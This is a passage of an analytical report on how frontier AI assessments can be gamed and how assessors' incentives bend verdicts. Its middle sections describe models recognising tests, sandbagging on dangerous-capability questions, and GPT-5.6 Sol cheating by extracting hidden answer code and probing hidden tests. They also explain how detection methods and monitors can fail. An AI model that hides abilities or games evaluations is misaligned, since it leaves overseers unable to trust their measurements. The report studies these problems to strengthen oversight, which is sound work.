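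The size of the benefit is less clear. Singh and colleagues wrote in one place that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. LMArena pointed out that these figures come from a simulation and depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated the effect of pre-release testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that new votes would gradually remove it. Users would prefer a model with an 11-point lead only about 52% of the time.

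LMArena's estimate seems more realistic for the gain from luck alone. Fifty tests would produce an 11-point gain if each score had a typical error of about 5 points, which is plausible with that many votes. But developers also choose among versions that really differ. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That is fair if the chosen version is also better in ways other than pleasing Arena's voters.

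The two sides also disagreed about how much of Arena's data went to open models, mostly because they defined "open" differently. LMArena said open models accounted for 40.9%, not 8.8%. Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download. These add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Both sides had something at stake, since most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

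Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many private versions each provider could test, for example to three at a time. Arena has done neither. Its September 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025) still allowed several private versions but marked their scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrived after release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) added that nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and made the selection of public models for contests more even. The preliminary label deals with luck reasonably well because the new votes correct the score. A safety assessor who tests a model once, just before release, has no later results to correct a lucky score.

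### Training on the test questions

Test contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, have entered a model's training data. A developer can add them on purpose or collect them by accident in text from the web. A model trained to refuse 200 known questions about pathogens could pass a test made of those questions and still answer another pathogen question that wasn't on the test.

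Singh and colleagues measured how much a developer could gain from Arena's data. They trained three copies of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions from Arena users. The win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the improvement did not carry over to that test.

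LMArena replied that the experiment did not measure votes on the live site, because an AI judge had chosen the winners on a fixed set of questions. That is a reasonable limit on the result. The training may also have taught the model something useful, since real people had asked those questions. But the experiment does show that training on similar questions can double a model's score on one test without improving its score on another.

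A test that keeps adding new questions can still repeat old ones. Singh and colleagues examined Arena questions and found that 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. A developer that had kept the December questions would have seen part of the January test.

Testing models on newly written questions can reveal contamination. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems to match a popular school mathematics benchmark. Some models' accuracy dropped by up to 8% on the new problems, while many of the strongest models did about as well on both sets. So contamination can inflate a score, but a high score on an old test doesn't prove that contamination inflated it.

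### Supplying a different model from the one on sale

Volkswagen's emissions fraud is the standard example of a product that performs differently under test. The company sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected the official laboratory test and switched on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University measured high emissions in 2014 by driving the cars with portable equipment on board, and US regulators made the fraud public in September 2015.

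Regulators had tested the same type of car that customers bought, so checking the car's identity would not have exposed the fraud. An AI developer could cheat more simply, by giving the assessor a different model from the one it releases. Assessors often ask for helpful-only versions that no customer can use, so a difference isn't suspicious in itself. The difference becomes substitution when the developer conceals it or lets readers believe the result applies to the public product.

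The closest public case in AI concerns Llama 4. In April 2025, Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on Chatbot Arena, where it did very well. Meta had released a different version for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Chatbot Arena's organisers wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder (2025) reported that the standard version ranked 32nd a few days later.

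The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was openly critical of the company by then, but he was describing his own employer's work. The word "Experimental" in the entry's name gave readers a hint. There seems to be no public case of a developer swapping models to obtain a safety clearance.

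When Arena publishes a score for an unreleased model, it now requires the developer to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one planned for release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it. Written confirmation makes a false statement easier to punish, but someone still has to detect the difference.

Most research on detecting model substitution concerns companies that sell access to other developers' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 connections offered by unofficial resellers. Eleven failed a check of the model's fingerprint, the characteristic pattern of its answers, and three more differed substantially from the official service. Although these resellers were not seeking clearances, a researcher who tests a model through one of them may publish a verdict on the wrong model, and a customer may rely on a clearance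 for a model that the reseller never supplies.

Large differences between models are fairly easy to detect, but small ones can be almost undetectable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025) note that earlier researchers had trained programs to tell different models apart by their writing with about 98% accuracy. Accuracy was about 80% for larger and smaller models from the same family. In Cai and colleagues' own tests, the programs did no better than guessing at distinguishing full models from compressed versions, which are cheaper to run. Asking a model about its own size or compression worked less than 5% of the time.

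*API-TAIL*, a method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, can detect a service that secretly replaces only some of its answers. As *API-TAIL* (2026) explains, the auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Honest companies use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first corrects for any shift across the batch. It then counts the scores still above 3. If scores followed a bell curve, only about one honest answer in 740 would be surprising enough to score above 3. Real scores don't follow the curve exactly, so the auditor sets the alarm threshold by running the real model under many legitimate settings.

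The table shows how often the method raised an alarm when a service advertised the Qwen3.8-27B model but used another model for 10% of 200 requests.

| Hidden substitute | Short answers | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Qwen release, outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Previous Qwen release, developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Smaller Qwen model | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek model | 100% | 100% |

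The detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. The same older Qwen release went undetected in ordinary use when it ran on its developer's platform, even with 400 requests, so a pass doesn't prove that a service is honest. Two earlier methods detected none of the comparable substitutions, but TokenRhythm adapted those methods itself, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

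This method requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to check a closed frontier model. An assessor could instead compare answers from the model it tested with answers from the public product. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) presents a statistical test for such comparisons. But when Cai and colleagues applied it to compressed versions of smaller models, the test detected them less than 20% of the time. A detected difference also needs an explanation, because the developer may only have changed a setting or added a safeguard.

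### Models that recognise a test

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by showing a model records of conversations and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,000 records from 61 datasets. Given one record of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

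A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, and if it does, it may not change its behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that models do change their behaviour. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

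Even imperfect recognition of tests could badly distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of cases when it believes the work is real and in 0.4% when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of tests, the assessor will measure a rate of about 0.8%. If it always recognises real work, customers will see a rate of 4%, about five times what the assessor measured.

Both studies used models from 2025. In June 2026, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not report how often either occurred. METR found the model's visible faults somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported them. It wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

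### Hiding an ability

Researchers call deliberate underperformance in a test "sandbagging". Much of the evidence comes from models that were told or trained to do it. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while maintaining their scores on harmless questions. This shows that the models could underperform selectively, but not that they would do so without being instructed.

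In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test and documents saying that a high score would lead the developer to remove their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%, although nobody had told it to do badly. The researchers built the scenario to give it a reason to do badly, so the result doesn't measure how often a model would do this in a normal assessment.

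The UK AI Security Institute then tested whether assessors could detect sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which hid abilities, and another team tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. Extra training worked best at bringing out the hidden abilities, and one correct demonstration of the task was enough. But the training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

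That weakness matters less to an assessor who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be. If extra training raises a score from 30% to 80%, the assessor should use the 80%, whatever caused the low score. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a model hiding a dangerous ability from an outside assessor on its own initiative, though a model that succeeded would leave little evidence.

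### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests that would check its work. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

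| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The estimates vary so much partly because METR has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 take a person 16 hours or more, as The Decoder noted, so a few results can change the estimate a lot. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

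The rule for scoring cheating can change whether an assessor clears a model. In an invented example, a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves eight honestly, fails four and cheats on eight. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the assessor discards those tasks and 80% if cheating counts as success. An assessor who clears models with success rates below 50% would clear this one only under the first rule.

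How to score cheating depends on the question being asked. Counting it as failure can understate what a model could do, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat, while counting it as success overstates the model's skill at the intended work. But if the question is whether the model could break into a computer system, finding hidden files may be the ability the assessor wants to measure.

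METR said that none of its three numbers was a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems and would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion did not depend on the scoring rule, but if a regulation had set a limit of, say, 40 hours, the rule would have determined whether the model exceeded it. An assessor should choose the rule before the test and publish the results under the alternatives, as METR did.

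Scoring rules can also change a ranking when no model cheats. Until October 2026, Arena scored how quickly a model recovered from its errors when using the command line, so a model that made no errors earned no credit. Many models changed position when Arena started counting errors instead, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

### What each remedy can catch

The easiest remedy is for the developer to register every version before testing starts, much as medical researchers register clinical trials before they know the results. The assessor then reports how many versions it tested and adjusts the pass mark to allow for luck. In the example with ten equal versions, it would have to raise the mark from 73 to about 75 to keep the chance of an undeserved pass at 7%. But the assessor still wouldn't know about versions that the developer tried on its own computers.

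New private questions also help against lucky results and memorised answers, because neither should carry over from an earlier test. They are expensive, though, and the assessor needs a new set for each test unless secure hardware hides the questions from the developer. New questions also don't help if a model recognises tests in general.

Identity checks are meant to detect whether one model has been substituted for another. For a closed model, a cryptographic commitment to the weights would be stronger evidence than comparing answers, provided that the assessor can also verify what customers receive. Volkswagen would have passed such a check, because the cars on the road were the same as those in the laboratory.

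Access to internals can help with nearly all these problems. Training records may reveal undisclosed model versions or test questions in the training data, and fine-tuning may bring out hidden abilities. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. But at the assurance levels available today, even deep access can't rule out major deception by the developer.

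Observing a model in real use is the most direct way to check whether it behaves well only in tests, and this kind of observation exposed Volkswagen. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring of how a company's systems behave between full audits. In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index based on real sessions with AI agents, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Arena's users may not be typical customers, and the index depends on how Arena scores each failure.

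Waiting for real use to show whether a model can help someone build a weapon is risky, because people may already have been harmed by the time there is evidence. Assessors therefore have to rely on new questions and extra training to test for dangerous abilities before release. They can study everyday conduct in real use, starting with the developer's own staff, whose use is easier to monitor and stop.

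## Assessors chosen and paid by those they assess

Catching a developer substituting one model for another helps only if the assessor reports it. In most assurance markets, the company being assessed chooses and pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe. There seems to be no public case of an AI assessor changing a verdict to keep a client. The closest example is the admission by METR and Redwood Research, after the Hugging Face review, that they hadn't wanted to deter developers from inviting evaluators in. The best evidence comes from factories in India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and measured the effects.

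### How a verdict bends without a bribe

Suppose two assessors grade the same 300 answers about pathogens from a developer's model, and 12 are borderline. The strict assessor counts ten of the 12 as dangerous and the lenient one counts two. Both can defend their grading. If the developer hires the lenient assessor again next year, and other developers do the same, the lenient assessor will grow and the strict one may close. This can happen even if neither ever changes a verdict for money. A strict assessor who notices the trend may also start giving developers the benefit of the doubt, perhaps without realising it.

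Individual staff can have their own reasons to be lenient. Koivula and Tlaie point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that some skilled assessors come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares for a certain period. An assessor who still held $400,000 of a developer's shares would lose $20,000 if her report cut their price by 5%. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. The rule is sensible, but it excludes some of the people who know a developer's systems best.

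Koivula and Tlaie also worry about assessors who later take jobs at companies they assessed. The effect of such job prospects is less clear. Someone who hopes to join a developer's safety team may want to avoid annoying the developer, or may want to impress it by finding something its own staff missed.

One historical example is Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Andersen also earned millions from consulting for Enron, and it reportedly ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but Enron mattered far more to the Houston office that ran the audit. An assessor's total income is therefore a poor measure of how much the people making a particular judgement depend on the client.

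### A model of rating shopping

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays them. In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), the economists Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro modelled how this affects ratings. In their model, each agency gets imperfect private information about whether an investment is good. The seller sees the proposed rating and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors take ratings at face value, while others allow for the agencies' incentives. An agency loses future profits if people discover that it inflated a rating.

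An agency that has bad news about an investment earns nothing by reporting it, because the seller won't buy a bad rating. If it inflates the rating, it earns a fee *F*, but there is a chance *q* that the investment fails and exposes it, at a cost of *R* in future profits. Inflation pays when

*F* > *q* × *R*

As a made-up example, if the fee is $500,000 and exposure would cost the agency $3 million in lost profits, the agency gains on average by inflating a rating whenever the chance of exposure is below one in six.

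Competition can make this worse. Two agencies that share a market each have less future profit to lose, so *R* falls. The seller can also consult both and publish only the better rating, which helps the seller even if both agencies are honest. If each agency wrongly approves a bad investment 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, the seller of a bad investment has a 36% chance of at least one approval from two agencies and 49% from three. Careful investors might wonder about the missing ratings, but trusting ones won't. Bolton and his co-authors also concluded that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely to expose the agencies.

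Not all of these assumptions fit AI assurance. A developer may pay for an assessment whatever the result. The rating agencies agreed to similar terms in 2008, when New York's attorney general negotiated upfront payment for their ratings. But a client who pays upfront can still choose someone else next time. An AI assessor is also less likely to be exposed, because a dangerous ability may go unnoticed for years, whereas a loan default is visible. On the other hand, there are few AI assessors, so each has more to lose from a ruined reputation. Many of their staff also took the job because they worry about AI, a kind of motive the model leaves out.

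### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the more polluting plants in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, have had to hire auditors. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in water and air, and report to the plant and the state regulator. A plant that submits no report can lose its water and electricity, an auditor who files false reports can lose its certification, and an audit firm may serve the same plant for at most three years in a row.

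Yet plants and auditors said that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300. Plants reported an average price of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement, with the regulator's help, at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half the plants, selected at random, had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the more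 accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of the plants that were under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but 59% of the re-checks were over it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

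| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in audits compared with re-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the 39% in the first row suggests that auditors were still altering some readings slightly.

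The result doesn't come from more honest auditors joining the new scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two sets of rules over the whole experiment, the readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules. This is also evidence that auditors who are close to their clients can be impartial with the right incentives.

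Plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for those plants, so they had the most to fear from an accurate report. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues gave reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

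The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they could not tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they had not randomised its timing. They estimated the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, and warned that these figures were far from definitive. Auditors and re-checkers might have learned to collude if the experiment had lasted longer than two years.

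### Why AI is harder to re-check

The experiment depended on re-checks that everyone could accept as close to the truth. Two teams with the same equipment can sample the same chimney ten days apart and compare their readings. Parts of an AI assessment can be re-checked in a similar way, because a second team can rerun the same prompts on the same model version and grade the answers again.

But no instrument measures whether a model would help a novice make a weapon or whether it is hiding its aims. If two assessors disagree on these questions, either could be right, and even if they agree, they may both have missed the same thing. An accuracy bonus based on agreement between assessors might reward them for using the usual method even when a new one would find more.

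Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity. AI developers mostly volunteer for assessments, so a developer assigned a strict assessor might cancel. The old system in Gujarat was also so corrupt that auditors routinely charged less than an honest audit would cost, and nobody has shown that AI assessors do this. These differences are reasons not to expect an 80% improvement from the same reforms in AI. The comparison of the same audit firms under both systems is more relevant, because it shows people with the same skills reporting differently when the client did not choose and pay them.

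### The Delve affair

Delve is an American start-up that sells software for getting security certifications. Its customers often want a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm's opinion on a company's security controls, because large buyers ask for one. The dispute about Delve concerns this kind of certification, not the assessment of AI models.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's clients accused the company of writing auditors' conclusions before any independent review (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer relied partly on client reports from a spreadsheet that had been publicly accessible, and alleged that the reports were identical and that two audit firms had approved them for more than 99% of clients over six months. The writer also alleged that Delve's software had supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, and admitted that their own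 company had adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them.

Delve denied supplying fake evidence, saying "Draft templates are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence,'" according to AIChief's *delve accused of fake compliance deception*. It said that customers could choose their own auditor or one from its network of independent, accredited firms, which other compliance companies also used. Templates are common in this business, and the more serious question is who wrote the auditors' conclusions. Dated drafts from Delve and the audit firms could probably show this.

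Without a finding by a court, a regulator or a professional body, the central accusations against Delve remain unproven. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, described them as disputed and the situation as still unfolding. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reported that Delve's chief operating officer wrote that the company and Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed it, "have parted ways". An investor may leave because of bad publicity, so the split doesn't confirm the accusations.

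If the writer's account is accurate, Delve first offered a SOC 2 report for $15,000, then dropped the price to $6,000, with a second certification and a penetration test included, when the client threatened to go to a competitor. A low price doesn't prove that anyone skipped the work, but a buyer who mainly wants the certificate has little reason to pay for a more thorough audit. Mondaq suggests that readers should be curious when dozens of companies all report zero incidents. Each report may look fine until someone compares it with the others, as with the pollution readings in Gujarat.

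### BF Borgers

In another case, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the accounting firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, in May 2024 with fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings by public companies. The SEC's order found that staff had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new, and had recorded planning meetings that never happened. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC permanently barred both from auditing public companies.

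The SEC found that the firm had also deceived its clients about the quality of its work, so the case doesn't show that clients demanded lenient audits. The market accepted the firm's empty audits from January 2021 to June 2023, although US law had put auditors of public companies under a dedicated oversight body two decades earlier. Clients who had done nothing wrong later had to find new auditors.

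### Who pays assessors of frontier AI

METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times. That policy would rule out a fee from OpenAI for the Hugging Face review, and METR planned to use its own money for its work inside Anthropic. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. An assessor funded by donations doesn't depend on its clients for money, but donations can't remove personal ties, and donors may own shares in AI companies.

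Philanthropic grants also paid for Apollo Research's start in 2023. To judge its reports on OpenAI, readers will need to know who paid for the six researchers there and how much of Apollo's income comes from developers.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. It acknowledges the weakness of this arrangement and says that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Until then, Anthropic plans to use different assessors under different funding arrangements, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports. If assessors with different funding examined the same question, readers could at least see whether the one Anthropic paid was consistently more lenient.

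In its September open letter, AI Evaluator Forum asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture probably fails this condition, because in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. A negative assessment of Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

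Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, the payments would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Faculty, the unit that leads the work, is much smaller and could depend heavily on that money, as Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron. Accenture is free to do similar work for other developers, which would reduce that dependence.

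A developer can also reward an assessor with access. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and SecureBio is in the lowest, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. SecureBio is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards. This creates much the same incentive as a fee, because the company under review decides whether its reviewer gets more access. There may be good reasons to start with a trial, and nothing suggests that SecureBio will soften its review.

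METR has shown that an assessor in this position can publish findings that are awkward for the company it assesses. In November 2026 it reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, although Anthropic's chief executive had been calling for a slower pace (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had "complete independence" to form its conclusions, though he acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot. The report is only limited evidence of independence, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and many investors would have welcomed news of faster progress.

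### Pooled funding

Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and estimate a top company's contribution for 2025 at about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

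Five companies would raise between $50 million and $250 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit of a company costs $1 million or more, so even $50 million could pay for several dozen. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since many of the field's few dozen organisations couldn't do such an audit.

A fund would also still depend somewhat on the developers if they could leave it. If five developers contributed equally and one left over an assessor's verdict, the fund would lose a fifth of its budget. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, which the developers themselves created, could provide the first money. That would be a quick way to start, but a compulsory levy would be safer later.

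### Random assignment and vetoes

If assessors are assigned at random, they can't win more work by being lenient. This can work even with only two qualified assessors, as long as the developer can't refuse the one it is assigned. Developers will want a right to refuse, though, because they have to trust the assessor with their secrets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that six assessors are qualified to test a model for biological risks. Their chances of wrongly clearing a dangerous model are 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 45%, and the developer knows roughly who is strict.

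| How the assessor is chosen | Chance of a false clearance |
|---|---|
| The developer chooses | 45% |
| At random, after the developer vetoes two | 26% |
| At random, after the developer vetoes one | 23% |
| At random, no vetoes | 20% |

Even with two vetoes, the developer loses most of the benefit of choosing its assessor. But vetoes would again leave strict assessors with less work. It would be better if the fund decided whether each objection was justified and published how often each developer objected.

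### Rotation

Koivula and Tlaie also recommend replacing an assessor after a set period, as the United Kingdom requires for auditors of listed companies. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation does little on its own, because a plant could replace one lenient auditor with another.

Rotation also takes up time when each new assessor has to learn a developer's systems. If that takes three months, it uses a quarter of a one-year appointment but only a twelfth of a three-year one. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors and suggest longer assignments for them. In AI, frequent rotation would also expose each developer's secrets to more people who work for its competitors. A term of about three years, with an assessor the developer did not choose, seems a reasonable compromise.

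### Disclosure and re-checks

Disclosing conflicts of interest doesn't require extra assessors. A report can state who paid for the assessment, what share of the assessor's income came from the developer, what other business the two do together, and whether any of the assessor's staff hold shares in the developer or have recently worked there. Disclosure doesn't remove the bias, and readers can't tell how much to allow for it.

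It would help more to register every assessment before it begins, including those the developer later abandons. If a developer consulted three assessors and published one favourable report, readers would know about the other two. Developers may object that the register would reveal their release plans, but entries could stay secret until the model is public.

Re-checks are more expensive. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, repeating one limited-assurance audit in five would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 to the cost of each audit, and ten audits would need enough staff for twelve. Re-grading a sample of the answers is much cheaper. If an assessor had wrongly marked 5% of the answers as harmless, a random sample of 100 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of those answers. But re-grading can't reveal a test that the assessor chose not to run.

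The engineering colleges in Gujarat weren't allowed to audit the plants they re-checked, so they had no clients there to please. Most people qualified to re-check an AI assessment work for organisations that want the same contracts or access. Government institutes have less to gain, but they need the developer's consent. The developer should therefore have to agree to a possible re-check before the first assessment starts, when it doesn't yet know whether the verdict will be favourable.

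## Whether a misleading clearance is worse than none

Random assignment and re-checks would reduce false clearances, but some dangerous systems would still pass. A false clearance could leave people less safe than no assessment if it leads them to drop precautions that would have worked. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens with frontier AI. The available evidence comes from experiments on other machines, breast implants and hiring software.

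### The argument in three premises

The argument that a misleading clearance does more harm than no clearance has three premises:

1. People act on clearances.
2. They then relax their own precautions.
3. The caution they lose outweighs the dangers the assessor catches.

The certification business depends on people acting on clearances. Large buyers ask software suppliers for SOC 2 reports, and a manufacturer can't legally sell a breast implant in the European Union without a certificate. But people can also ignore or discount a clearance. Most people who use a frontier model have probably never read an outside assessment of it, and companies may choose models mainly on price and ability.

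In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people monitor a system less carefully when a computer also monitors it. Students flew a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges. Those without a computer's help noticed 97% of the events in one set. Others had a computer that usually alerted them to events but gave no alert for these, and they noticed only 59%, although the gauges still showed them.

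People don't always become less careful when they feel safer, however. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, which cancelled out the benefit. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat-belt laws saved lives, with no significant sign that drivers had become more reckless.

The flight experiment also gives some support to the third premise, because the students' vigilance had worked well and they lost a lot of it. The best objection is that relying parties often have little useful caution to lose. For example, a customer who buys a chatbot to answer emails would not have checked whether it could help a stranger grow a pathogen.

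### When assurance makes matters worse

Let *d* be the share of dangerous systems that the assessor catches, *u* the share that users would catch unaided, and *v* the share they catch among the dangerous systems the assessor has cleared. "Catching" a system here includes refusing to use it, or restricting it until it can't do harm. The assessor misses 1 − *d* of the dangerous systems, and users then miss 1 − *v* of those. With no assessor, users miss 1 − *u*. Assurance therefore makes matters worse when

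(1 − *d*)(1 − *v*) > 1 − *u*

The table shows how many of ten dangerous systems go undetected if users would catch half of them unaided. With no assessor, five go undetected.

| Assessor catches | Users stop checking (*v* = 0) | Users catch 25% of what remains | Users catch 50% of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 20% | 8 | 6 | 4 |

If users stop checking altogether, the assessor has to catch more than they would have caught themselves. If they catch as large a share of the cleared systems as they would have caught of all of them, even a poor assessor helps. In general, the assessor breaks even at

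*d* = (*u* − *v*) ÷ (1 − *v*)

In the flight experiment, *u* was 97% and *v* was 59%, so the computer would have to catch about 93% of events for students using it to do as well as students without it. This threshold is high mainly because the students did so well unaided. If they had noticed only 65% of events on their own, with *v* unchanged, the computer would have needed to catch only about 15%.

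*v* can be low even when users are as careful as before, because the assessor may already have caught the easy cases. Suppose users can catch five of ten dangerous systems on their own, and the assessor catches four of those five. Equally careful users will then find only one of the six cleared systems, so *v* is 17%. Five dangerous systems go undetected with or without the assessor, so its fee is wasted but it does no harm.

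### What the formula omits

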